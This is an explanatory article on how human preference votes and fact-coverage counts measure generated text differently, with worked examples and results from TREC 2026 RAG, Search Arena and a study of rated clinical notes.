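# Readability versus Factual Coverage in Human Judgments of Generated Text

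## Preference, coverage and the validation of metrics

Developers of chatbots, summarizers and other programs that write text have two main ways to judge the output. They can ask people which of two texts they prefer, or list the facts a good answer needs and count how many each text contains. Researchers often use the first method to check the second, trusting an automatic scoring procedure if its results agree with human preferences. This works only to the extent that people choose texts for their content, and they can prefer one text to another for many other reasons.

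Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to check before buying a used electric car, and the chatbot writes two versions of the answer. Both contain the same ten facts, including how to find out the battery's remaining capacity, whether the battery warranty passes to a new owner, and which charging plug the car takes. One version puts the facts in short sections under headings, and the other puts them in three dense paragraphs. If a hundred people compared the two, most may well pick the version with headings. Since the versions are equal by a count of facts, it is unclear what that choice measures.

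The headings may have made the facts quicker to find, which is a real gain for a buyer standing in a car park, or they may only have made the answer look more careful. Some people may have skimmed the dense version and missed half of it, so for them it did contain fewer facts. Others may have had no view and pressed a button because the task required a choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on training chatbots from human choices, borrows a distinction from psychometrics between a construct, the quality a researcher wants to measure, and an indicator, the response that stands in for it. When people judge which answer is more "helpful", one may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Even if each answers sincerely and consistently, the total mixes different constructs. Ghafouri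 and colleagues add that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They do not dismiss votes in general, and they expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, but stability is harder to assume when both answers contain the same facts.

### The terms

A *rater* is anyone who judges generated text, whether a paid crowdworker, an expert or an ordinary user. An *overall preference* is a rater's single verdict on which of two texts is better, or a single score for one text, without separate judgments on individual criteria. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) described the single overall score as the de facto standard for open-ended writing tasks, and objected that it hides the trade-offs behind the verdict. For example, if a rater prefers the version with headings, the vote doesn't show whether the headings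 were the reason.

*Coverage* is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that a text does contain. *Factual accuracy* is the share of a text's own statements that are true. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define the same two quantities under the names factual recall and factual precision, and the difference lies in what goes under the line:

coverage = needed facts that the text contains ÷ all needed facts

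factual accuracy = statements in the text that the evidence supports ÷ all statements in the text

An answer about used electric cars that makes six true statements, all on the list of ten facts, has an accuracy of 100% and a coverage of 60%. An answer that contains all ten facts and ten further statements, five of them false, has an accuracy of 75% and a coverage of 100%. Many automated fact checks compute only accuracy, and Jafari and colleagues object that such checks miss whatever a text leaves out. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) makes the same objection, with the example of an answer that is correct but omits the more important facts. Accuracy and coverage also depend on who draws up the list and how finely they split a text into facts.

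*Presentation* is how a text delivers its content: formatting, length, sentence difficulty, order and tone. Length is only partly a matter of presentation, because a longer text has room for more facts.

A *metric* is an automatic procedure for scoring a text. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, trace the development of metrics from BLEU and ROUGE to the *LLM judge*. BLEU (2002, for translation) and ROUGE (2004, for summaries) count the words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. Later metrics compare meanings as numerical vectors. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, distinguish three uses for such a judge: picking the better of two answers, grading one answer alone, and grading an answer against a reference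 solution.

### From votes to a ranking

The best-known source of overall preferences is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, where anyone can compare language models for free. A visitor types a prompt and gets two anonymous answers side by side. The visitor then chooses "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the answers (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The platform chooses the pairs, so a simple count of wins would overrate any model that happened to be paired with weak opponents.

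Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, deal with this by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each system one number, its rating, and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two ratings. If *d* is A's rating minus B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the ratings are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. To fit the model, a statistician finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so one rating can be set to any value, and Chiang and colleagues set it to zero. They also weight each vote to correct for the platform showing some pairs more often than others.

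Suppose system A always writes like the version with headings, system B always writes like the dense one with the same facts, and A wins 75 of 100 votes. The odds are 3 to 1, so the formula puts the difference at the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Many rankings convert this to the chess rating scale, on which 400 points correspond to tenfold odds. *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes a system for scientific peer review, reports its ratings this way, anchored at 1000, and counts each tie as half a win for each side. A leads B by 191 points on this scale. If B wins 60 of 100 votes against a third system, C, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 70 points. The differences add, so A is 261 points above C, and the model predicts that A would win about 82% of votes against C even though nobody has compared the two.

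A's lead over B is a sound forecast of votes, but it does not measure any difference in coverage. The ranking uses only who won and against whom, so a lead that comes from headings looks the same as one that comes from four extra facts. A single score per system also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which might happen if raters judged by layout in one pairing and by content in another.

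### How preference became the standard for metrics

*Metric validation*, or meta-evaluation, tests whether a metric measures what it should. A researcher scores a collection of texts with the metric, asks raters about the same texts, and measures how closely the scores and judgments agree. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instance-level agreement, which compares metric and rater text by text, from system-level agreement, which compares them after averaging over each system's texts. A metric that counts facts correctly gives the two versions of the used-car answer the same score, but the raters split 75 to 25, so this pair lowers the metric's measured agreement with raters even though its count is correct.

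According to Oliva and colleagues, the developers of most metrics since BLEU have introduced them with a correlation against human judgments on a particular task. The kind of judgment has changed. Hwang and colleagues describe comparison with pairwise human preferences as standard practice for validating LLM judges of long research reports, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which tests panels of LLM judges, uses Chatbot Arena votes as ground truth in one of its comparisons.

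The simplest reason to validate metrics against human preference is that open-ended tasks leave few alternatives. A translator can write a reference version of a sentence, but a question about used cars has no single correct reply. Zheng and colleagues judged metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU ineffective for questions of that sort. A rater can say which of two answers is better without a reference answer.

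Preferences are also easy to collect. Chiang and colleagues asked website visitors only to choose between responses, because tens of thousands of people would hardly apply a grading scale in the same way. Hwang and colleagues note that comparisons are easier for experts too, since they need not learn a precise definition of every criterion, and that comparing texts directly can bring out fine distinctions that absolute scores miss. A vote costs less than having a specialist write a fact list for every question and check each answer against it, but Zheng and colleagues still called human evaluation exceptionally slow and costly, and proposed LLM judges for that reason. Researchers save time and money by collecting votes once, showing that a metric agrees with them, and then using the metric instead of collecting more votes, so the metric's later results depend heavily on that one demonstration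 of agreement.

There is also a more principled reason to rely on human preference. Zheng and colleagues regard it as a direct measure of how useful a chatbot is in open-ended conversation. People use chatbots for their own purposes, so their preferences are at least part of what makes a response good. A list of facts written by someone else may miss the point of the user's question.

The argument depends on raters who can recognize what matters. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *JudgeBench* that validating LLM judges on crowd votes assumes raters are objective and make no mistakes. They think this may hold for straightforward questions but expect it to fail for hard ones. Consistency among raters does not solve the problem, since they could agree because they all favour headings. Narayanan (2026) points out in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that reliability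 measures whether raters agree with one another, not whether their ratings capture the intended quality.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The complaint that people prefer style to substance can refer to at least four situations. Small changes to the used-car answers produce each one.

**Equal coverage, different presentation.** The two answers in the original pair contain the same facts and differ only in presentation, so if the votes depart from an even split by more than chance, presentation influenced them. Of the four situations, this is the only clean test of the effect of presentation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the general reasoning for LLM judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They treat an evaluator as a measuring instrument, whose verdict should change if and only if an edit changes the quality being measured. Which edits should change the verdict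 therefore depends on the criterion. A change of register matters a great deal when judging tone, but not when judging whether a claim fits its evidence. Similarly, adding headings doesn't change coverage but may well make an answer easier to use, so a rater told only to pick the better answer makes no mistake by choosing the one with headings. The test can show that presentation affected the choice, but not whether it should have.

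The two texts also have to be a *matched pair*, with the same facts and differences only in presentation. If the version with headings is also a hundred words shorter, we cannot use the votes to separate the effect of headings from the effect of brevity.

Suppose three facts, including the warranty, were cut from the version with headings and most raters still chose it. They would then prefer the text with lower coverage, and there are several possible reasons. The layout may have outweighed the missing facts. The raters may not have noticed the gap, since nothing on the page marks an omission. Or they may have noticed and not cared because the three facts are of little use to a buyer, in which case the problem is the list of facts used to measure coverage. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from an evaluation of systems that search documents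 and write cited reports. The two systems differed in underlying model and workflow as well as in style, so the preference has no single obvious cause.

**Factual errors that raters miss.** If the three facts are restored but the version with headings now also says that battery warranties usually run for fifteen years, when eight is typical, its coverage is complete but it is less accurate. A rater who chooses this version may not know about the error. Hosking and colleagues expect this to be common, because raters look for shortcuts and judging fluency takes less effort than checking facts. Tan and colleagues propose that LLM judges should consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. By that standard, missing the error is a mistake, but preferring headings is legitimate when both answers are correct. Telling the rater about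 the warranty error may also change their vote, whereas fact-checking would not change a preference for headings.

If the dense version were doubled from 300 words to 600, the added text might repeat the ten facts in other words, or it might explain how to read a battery report. The word count would be the same either way. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) attribute preference to two factors, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and generally grows with length. On this account, a judge that favours longer answers may be favouring information. But they measure information mass by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how unpredictable the text is, and unpredictable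 text need not contain any fact the reader needed.

Researchers can test the effect of length by pairing an answer with a longer version that adds words but no facts. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had a language model reword the list without adding information, and placed the reworded copy before the original, so that five items became ten. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) cautions that lengthening an answer may also change its fluency or style, in which case the two versions differ in more than length.

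## How the facts in an answer are counted

Someone must list the facts before raters can check whether two answers contain the same ones. Each item on the list is an *atomic fact*, the smallest statement that a rater can mark as present or absent in a text. Researchers who evaluate search systems call it a nugget, and those who evaluate summaries call it a content unit. In an answer about used electric cars, "The battery warranty passes to a new owner" is one atomic fact. "The warranty lasts eight years and passes to a new owner" is two, because an answer could contain either half without the other.

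A full count has four steps. First, a person writes the list of facts, or a language model extracts it from documents. Each fact is then labeled vital or merely useful. Next, a rater or a model checks every answer against the list and marks each fact as fully, partly or not supported. Finally, a formula turns the marks into a score. "Supported" means only that the answer contains the fact, not that a source backs it up.

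### From hand-written lists to language models

The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests many research groups' systems on shared questions. According to NIST's *Overview*, the 2003 question-answering track included definition questions alongside questions with short factual answers. A definition can be partly right, so it needs more than a right-or-wrong mark. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), Voorhees tested a way to score such answers on 25 definition questions. A rater collected facts about the subject from the systems' responses and the question writer's definition, decided which were vital, and looked for each one in each response. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" the list had six facts, three of them vital (Reeve's acting, accident and treatment). A sample response contained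 two of those three, so its coverage of vital facts was 2/3.

Voorhees also wanted to penalize padding, ideally by dividing the number of listed facts in a response by the total number of facts in it. But raters could not count all the facts in text such as "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'." Instead, Voorhees allowed each response 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every listed fact it contained, and marked down responses that ran over. The final score treated coverage as five times as important as brevity.

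A single rater judged which facts were vital. Nenkova and Passonneau's Pyramid method, described in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), instead bases importance on what several people include when they summarize the same documents. Each content unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one set about the Lockerbie bombing, all four summaries mentioned that two Libyans were accused, so that unit has weight 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has weight 3.

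A summary's Pyramid score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. If two units weigh 4 and four weigh 3, the best four-unit summary totals 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, and a summary whose units weigh 4, 3, 3 and 1 scores 11 ÷ 14, or 0.79. The score doesn't quite measure coverage, because the formula compares a summary only with others that have the same number of units. A summary with a single unit of weight 4 would score a perfect 1.

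Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the procedure so that they could use it on thousands of summaries, and called their facts Atomic Content Units. They wrote the facts themselves from one reference summary per article, at two to five minutes each, and paid crowdworkers to mark every fact as present or absent. They used no vital labels, weights or partial credit. Partial credit is hard to judge consistently. An earlier summarization evaluation had asked judges what percentage of a unit's meaning a summary expressed, and Nenkova and Passonneau cite a finding that people agreed with their own previous judgment only 82% of the time.

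The AutoNuggetizer uses a language model both to write the list of facts and to mark answers against it. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used it to evaluate systems that search documents and write answers from them. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the relevant documents in batches and keeps revising a list of at most 30 facts, each up to twelve words long. It labels every fact "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the top 20. The model then marks each answer against the list, up to ten facts at a time. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters at NIST needed about two and a half hours to write the list for one question from scratch, and about an hour to edit a list that the model had drafted.

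### From marks to a score

Coverage is the number of matched facts divided by the number of listed facts. Evaluators must decide what counts as a match and which facts to include. Strict scoring gives one point for full support and nothing for partial support, while lenient scoring gives half a point for partial support. Either method can be applied to all the facts or only the vital ones. Pradeep and colleagues also define a weighted score in which an "okay" fact counts half as much as a vital one.

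Suppose six of the ten used-car facts are vital and the other four are useful. An answer fully supports four of the vital facts and partly supports one. It fully supports one of the useful facts and partly supports two.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All facts, strict | 5 ÷ 10 | 0.50 |
| All facts, lenient | (5 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10 | 0.65 |
| Vital only, strict | 4 ÷ 6 | 0.67 |
| Weighted, lenient | (4.5 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ (6 + 0.5 × 4) | 0.69 |
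| Vital only, lenient | 4.5 ÷ 6 | 0.75 |

The choice can also change which answer wins. If the list has six vital and four useful facts, an answer with only the six vital facts beats one with five vital and four useful facts on the vital-only score (1.00 to 0.83) but loses on the all-fact score (0.60 to 0.90). Pradeep and colleagues made the strict vital-only score their main one. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, found that score too strict for short lists and used the lenient all-fact score.

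None of these scores takes length into account. Liu and colleagues therefore report a second, normalized score next to raw coverage:

normalized score = coverage × exp(min(0, (1 − candidate length ÷ reference length) ÷ α))

Both lengths are in words. If the candidate text is no longer than the reference, the exponent is zero and the score stays the same, so a shorter text gets no bonus. If the candidate is longer, the score shrinks as the text grows, and a smaller α makes it shrink faster.

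With a list of ten facts, a 50-word reference and α = 1, a 75-word text that contains eight of the facts has a raw coverage of 0.80. It is 1.5 times as long as the reference, so the exponent is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the normalized score is 0.80 × 0.61, or about 0.49. A 50-word text with six facts scores 0.60 on both measures, so it ranks below the longer text on raw coverage but above it after normalization.

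That α is only illustrative. Liu and colleagues chose values that removed the correlation between score and length in their own data: 2 and 5 for two collections of news summaries, and 0.5 for summaries of dialogues. With α = 2, the longer text would score 0.62 and still rank higher; the order reverses only when α is below about 1.74. Their results do include small reversals. For example, a summarizer called GSum scored slightly higher than another, BRIO, on raw coverage (44.5% to 44.0%) but lower after normalization (34.9 to 37.2), because its summaries averaged 78 words and BRIO's averaged 70. But removing the correlation doesn't measure how much an extra sentence burdens a reader. If the longer summaries contained more of the needed facts, the correction removes some of the score they deserved.

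### Where the count breaks

The list of facts causes the most trouble. Pradeep and colleagues show one answer, to a question about African rulers' part in the triangular trade, scored against two lists. On the automatic list, the model marked four of the nine vital facts as fully supported, a strict score of 0.44. On a list that a NIST rater had edited, the rater marked only one of six as fully supported, a score of 0.17. The marking also differed. Both lists included the fact that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer mentions the coast but no forts, and the model marked this fact as fully supported, while the rater marked it as unsupported.

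Raters also disagree about which facts are important. In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) asked nine more people to relabel the TREC facts as vital or okay, and each person's labels produced a somewhat different ranking of systems. Lin and Demner-Fushman saw the disagreements as legitimate differences of opinion. A short list of vital facts makes the problem worse. For a question about the F16 fighter jet, the only vital fact was that the first ones were built in 1974, so an answer without that date scored zero whatever else it contained. In the 2003 evaluation, the median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions. Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed weighting each fact by the number of raters who call it vital, as the Pyramid method does with summaries. With Atomic Content Units, every fact counts equally, so the charging plug would count as much as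 the battery's remaining capacity.

No list of facts is ever complete. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 distinct units in four 100-word summaries and about 60 in ten. They also cite an analysis of fifty summaries of a single 600-word document, which found 256 units. If an answer about buying a used car includes advice to check for open safety recalls, but the list doesn't, the advice adds nothing to the score and can lower it if there is a length penalty.

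A false statement, by contrast, may not lower the score at all, as with the fifteen-year battery warranty. Pradeep and colleagues state that their scores do not take invented content into account, so factual accuracy needs a separate check.

Longer texts also have an advantage. In the 2024 TREC answers, which had a limit of 400 words, Pradeep and colleagues found that coverage generally rose with length, although it still varied widely among answers of equal length. Zendel and colleagues report the same tendency for 2026. Within a topic, the correlation between length and coverage averaged 0.42 with human-written criteria and, on a different set of topics, 0.72 with automatic lists. Some of this advantage is deserved, but plain coverage does not penalize extra length. Voorhees pointed out that a system could get a perfect score on every question by returning the entire document collection.

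### How well the counts agree

People agree fairly well when they check a summary against a list of facts. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the α in their length penalty), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was about 0.76 for the summaries' scores and 0.75 for individual facts, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 among crowdworkers in two earlier collections. These figures measure agreement about whether the listed facts appear in a summary, not whether the list contains the right facts.

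Automatic lists are more reliable for ranking systems than for judging single answers. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scores with NIST raters' scores for 45 sets of answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On the strict vital-only score, tau was 0.89 where raters had edited the model's draft lists and 0.73 where they had written the lists from scratch. Leaving ties aside, the two methods put about 94% and 86% of pairs of systems in the same order. Agreement was easier to reach with the edited lists because they began as the model's own drafts, and the comparison with lists from scratch used fewer questions. On individual questions, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54, and Pradeep and colleagues call the automatic method inadequate for diagnosing single answers.

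Much of the disagreement came from the lists. When raters supplied the edited lists and the model did only the marking, average agreement on individual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. The remaining disagreement was often about partial support. The model marked 19% of facts as partially supported, and the raters marked 7%.

A poor list of units can also rank systems well, so high agreement on rankings doesn't show that a list is good. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) replaced human-written units with cruder ones and compared the resulting scores with human Pyramid scores. Splitting the reference summary into sentences gave system-level correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.95 to 0.99 from human-written units. Differences appeared when they scored single summaries. On a collection of very short ones, the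 correlation was 0.70 for human-written units, 0.58 for units from GPT-4 and 0.37 for whole sentences. The human-written units had some advantage here because the Pyramid scores were built on them.

In the most recent comparison, the TREC 2026 organizers scored the same 25 topics with manual and automatic lists, using one language model to do the marking for both. According to Zendel and colleagues, the median strict vital-only score was 0.49 on the manual lists and 0.16 on the automatic ones, although their own seven systems ranked in nearly the same order on both. A coverage of 49% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which list was used. Two topics had no vital facts even on the manual lists, so a perfect system could have averaged only 0.92.

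### What "equally complete" can mean

Scores depend on which facts are listed and how they are marked, so evaluators need a tolerance within which two texts count as tied. Nenkova and Passonneau treated summaries whose scores differed by less than 0.06 as about equally informative, partly because annotating the same summaries a second time could change a score by that much. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.07, or 0.1 for shorter lists. Their lists averaged about 12.5 facts, so a fully supported fact added about 0.08 to the score, enough to break a tie, while a partly supported fact added only 0.04. On a list of 20 facts, missing a whole fact would lower the score by 0.05, still within the 0.07 tolerance.

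They chose the 0.07 threshold by trying a range of values and picking the one that divided pairs voters had called ties most evenly among a lead for one answer, a lead for the other and a tie. This is reasonable for studying votes, but less suitable for an independent test of whether votes follow coverage, because the votes have already helped to define equal coverage.

The number of references also matters. Nenkova and Passonneau took pairs of summaries that scored about equally against nine human summaries, and scored them again against just one. The pair now looked unequal in 41% of cases, but in only 5% when five references were used. A claim that two texts are equally complete is therefore much safer when the list of facts comes from several people's summaries than from a single reference.

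Two answers with the same score can contain different facts. If each includes six of ten listed facts, they may share only two. If one explains the warranty and the other the charging plug, a rater may prefer the first only because they need to know about the warranty. A matched pair therefore has to contain the same listed facts, and someone also has to check both answers for content that isn't on the list.

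## Studies that measure preference and coverage on the same texts

If people choose texts for their content, they should usually prefer the one with more of the needed facts. Researchers can test this using raters' judgments and fact counts for the same texts. Such data exist for reports with citations, answers from chatbots that search the web, notes of medical visits and summaries of online posts, although the studies measure coverage in quite different ways.

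### A strong preference without a lead in coverage

At TREC 2026, systems searched a large document collection and wrote reports with citations, up to 1,024 words long, for 119 requests. NIST's raters compared some of the reports side by side, and the organizers turned the raters' choices into Bradley-Terry ratings. Two teams give both ratings and coverage, for three systems in total. Zendel and colleagues entered owa-glm5, which runs on the open-weight model GLM-5, and sol-research-first, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the third system, DMLabRAGMerge.

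The raters judged each report as a whole for the 17 topics in Batch 1. For the 25 topics in Batch 2, they listed facts from source documents before comparing the reports. The coverage scores below are the share of items on a human-written list that each report fully supported, as graded by a language model.

| System | Batch 1 rating | Batch 1 coverage (vital / all) | Batch 2 rating | Batch 2 coverage (vital / all) |
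|---|---|---|---|---|
| owa-glm5 | 1213 | 0.853 / 0.821 | 1049 | 0.550 / 0.605 |
| sol-research-first | 1063 | 0.892 / 0.887 | 1125 | 0.684 / 0.702 |
| DMLabRAGMerge | 975 | 0.536 / 0.593 | 940 | 0.461 / 0.481 |

In Batch 1 the raters clearly preferred owa-glm5 to sol-research-first, although its coverage was lower. It led by 150 points, which means it would win about 70% of direct comparisons if the ratings follow the chess scale. It had the better record on 13 of the 17 topics. To see whether this could be luck, Zendel and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the differences between the two systems on each topic. The probability of getting a gap as large as the real one this way was 0.006.

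The difference in coverage is much less certain. It is 0.04 on vital items and 0.07 on all items, close to the margins within which earlier researchers treated two texts as equally informative. In the same batch, the vital scores of the team's top four systems by coverage ranged from 0.790 to 0.892, and even that spread was not statistically significant. Batch 1 is therefore good evidence that raters can strongly prefer one of two similarly complete systems, but weaker evidence that they preferred the less complete one.

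The gap was sometimes far wider on single topics. For a request about school safety, sol-research-first covered 75% of the vital items and 83% of all items, matching the highest all-item score in the track. The owa-glm5 report covered 25% and 33%. Yet owa-glm5 won 13 of its 14 comparisons on this topic, while sol-research-first won six, lost six and tied two.

The smallest list that could produce those percentages has six items, four of them vital, with five in one report and two in the other. If the list was that short, three items account for the whole difference, and anything else of value in the owa-glm5 report earned no credit. The raters may also not have noticed what was missing. Zendel and colleagues chose this topic because the two measures disagreed sharply on it, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

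### Readability and length as explanations

On the Batch 1 topics, owa-glm5's reports averaged 805 words and 17 references, while sol-research-first's averaged 951 words and 29 references. The owa-glm5 reports were also easier to read by the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs from sentence length and syllables per word. They averaged 15.7, about the level of a university student, while the sol-research-first reports averaged 22.2, about the level of someone several years into graduate study. Most of that gap comes from sentence length, which averaged 22 words for owa-glm5 and 35 for sol-research-first.

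Zendel and colleagues tested whether easier reading explained the votes. If it did, owa-glm5 should have won by more on topics where its readability advantage was larger. They found no clear sign of this. The correlation between the readability gap and the margin of preference was 0.27 (p = 0.30), and for length it was −0.15 (p = 0.56).

These results don't rule out an effect of readability. With 17 topics, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. And owa-glm5 was easier to read on every topic, so if raters dislike 35-word sentences, they may have penalized sol-research-first about equally throughout, leaving no pattern across topics. Any other consistent difference between the systems would fit the votes just as well, and Zendel and colleagues mention structure, tone and the handling of uncertainty. They conclude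 that readability is a plausible contributor.

Length may have raised coverage scores without raising preference. Longer reports tended to have higher coverage, but the raters in Batch 1 preferred the system whose reports were shorter on 15 of 17 topics. A developer who lengthened every report to include a few more listed facts might therefore raise coverage without making readers like the reports more.

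### Wider gaps in coverage

In Batch 2 the order reversed, and sol-research-first led by 76 points, which on the chess rating scale means winning about 61% of direct comparisons. Zendel and colleagues decline to attribute the reversal to the new procedure, because the difference between the systems was not significant across topics (p = 0.110) and the topics had also changed. The procedure may still have had an effect, since raters who had written a list of facts may have paid more attention to which report contained them.

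Another possible reason is that owa-glm5's reports were missing more in Batch 2, where sol-research-first led by 0.13 on vital facts, more than three times its lead in Batch 1. Raters might have switched their preference because of this even if they weighed coverage and readability the same way in both batches.

Part of the wider gap came from one failed report, on the legal rules for hiring with AI. After owa-glm5 wrote a 922-word draft, its review step prompted it to add a citation to the opening sentence. The model returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted that as the finished report. It scored zero for coverage and lost all eight comparisons, while sol-research-first covered every item on the list. Without this topic, the gap in vital coverage would fall from 0.13 to about 0.10, and the gap on all facts from 0.10 to 0.06. The eight losses also show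 that raters do penalize omissions when almost everything is missing.

DMLabRAGMerge scored below both other systems on ratings and coverage. Its program extracted single facts from documents, wrote each as a separate sentence, and put the sentences in the order it had selected them. Irankhah and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce a list of facts with weak transitions. In their analysis of the task, they had already noted that scoring against fact lists favors dense text, while a rater may also want organization and direct advice.

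The system's reports averaged 996 words but contained only 54% of the vital items in Batch 1, compared with a median of 72% for the track. Poor organization may well have lost the system votes, but the missing content may have too, so its low ratings don't prove that people reject complete but badly organized reports.

Preference and coverage rank the same system last of the three, but in one of the two batches they put the two stronger systems in opposite orders. Zendel and colleagues found a similar pattern using a language model in place of human raters. Before submitting, they had the model compare reports from six of their systems with reports from a baseline system. The system that lost every comparison also had the lowest official coverage of the six, but the preference and coverage rankings put three to five of the 15 pairs of systems in opposite orders, depending on the coverage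 score used.

### How often votes follow the fact count

Three systems are too few to show how often votes and coverage disagree. A much larger sample comes from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for language models that search the web. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues took 5,103 comparisons in which a user asked one question and voted on two answers. They used the AutoNuggetizer to list facts for each question and score both answers against that list. Users picked a winner in 3,475 of the comparisons.

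Users chose the answer with the higher fact score in 1,862 comparisons, which were 54.7% of those the first answer won and 52.5% of those the second won. They chose the answer with the lower fact score in 817 (24%). In the remaining 796 (23%), they picked a winner even though the two answers had nearly equal fact scores.

Comparing the agreement of about 54% with a coin toss is misleading because a fact score can also end in a near tie. When one answer had a clear lead on facts, users chose it in 1,862 of 2,679 cases, or 70%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues started from the idea that people prefer answers with more facts. They consider the result strong support for fact counting because this one feature predicted over half of the decided votes. They point out that organization, fluency, headings, tables and the display of citations could also have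 affected the votes. *Search Arena* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that the number of citations and the types of source influenced users.

The near ties on facts, pairs with nearly equal fact scores, are the closest these data come to a test at equal coverage. About a third of the pairs that users called ties were also near ties on facts. From that share, counting "both are bad" as a tie, we can estimate that users picked a winner in roughly 60% of the near ties on facts, only slightly less often than in all pairs (68%). Something other than the number of listed facts must have decided many of those votes, whether presentation, accuracy, the choice of facts or guesswork.

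Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to read both answers and name the better one. It agreed with the user in 2,298 of the decided comparisons and contradicted the user in 1,102. Both counts are higher than those for the fact scores because GPT-4.1 called only about 4% of comparisons a tie. When it named a winner, it matched the user 68% of the time, close to the 70% for fact scores, though the fact scores had an advantage because their figure excludes the closest pairs.

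In the basic version of the method, the language model built the list of facts from the two answers being compared, which limits what the scores can show about coverage. If neither answer mentioned an important fact, the list omitted it too, so both answers could still score well. A false statement could also get onto the list and earn credit for the answer that made it, and an answer that made more claims supplied more of the items used to judge it. The score is therefore best understood as a measure of which answer said more that seemed relevant. Adding text from the web pages that the answers cited barely changed the scores' agreement with users, which suggests the scores are stable but doesn't show that the lists were complete.

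Some of the reversals have nothing to do with presentation. One user typed only "Potatoes". The first answer covered history and nutritional value, and the second covered varieties and ways to cook them. The first had the higher fact score, but the user chose the second, perhaps because they wanted to cook. Reversals occurred in 19% of comparisons for ambiguous and many-sided questions, and in 16% for questions that required a lot of knowledge. When a question has several reasonable readings, a single list of facts can easily suit the wrong one.

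### Omissions in highly rated clinical notes

A doctor reading a note of their own consultation knows what was said, so they should be better placed than most Search Arena visitors to notice an omission. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) studied notes from a commercial program that transcribes medical visits and drafts the clinician's record. Clinicians could rate each note from 1 to 5. For 1,446 rated notes, the researchers had a language model extract the facts of the case from the transcript and check which ones the note had wrongly left out. They also checked for other problems, such as unsupported statements. None of the LLM judges saw the clinicians' ratings.

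Even notes with the top rating left out about 21% of the case facts, and about 6% of their sentences lacked support in the transcript. The researchers also combined six kinds of defect into one defect score for each note. The average score fell with each step up in rating from 1 to 5. But the correlation between defect score and rating was only −0.15, so differences in defects account for about 2% of the variation in how the notes ranked.

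The 21% omission rate is less alarming when compared with expert-written notes. The same researchers asked clinicians to review 40 such notes from a public benchmark. After the team settled disagreements between the clinicians and the LLM judge, 18% of the case facts were still judged wrongly missing, and every note had at least one such omission. Leaving out around a fifth of the facts may be normal for a clinical note, or the lists of facts may include more than clinical practice requires. The LLM judge also made mistakes on the benchmark, where only 56% of the omissions it flagged matched the clinicians' original labels, and it found 79% of the omissions they had marked. If it performed the same way on the rated notes, the true rate would be nearer 15%.

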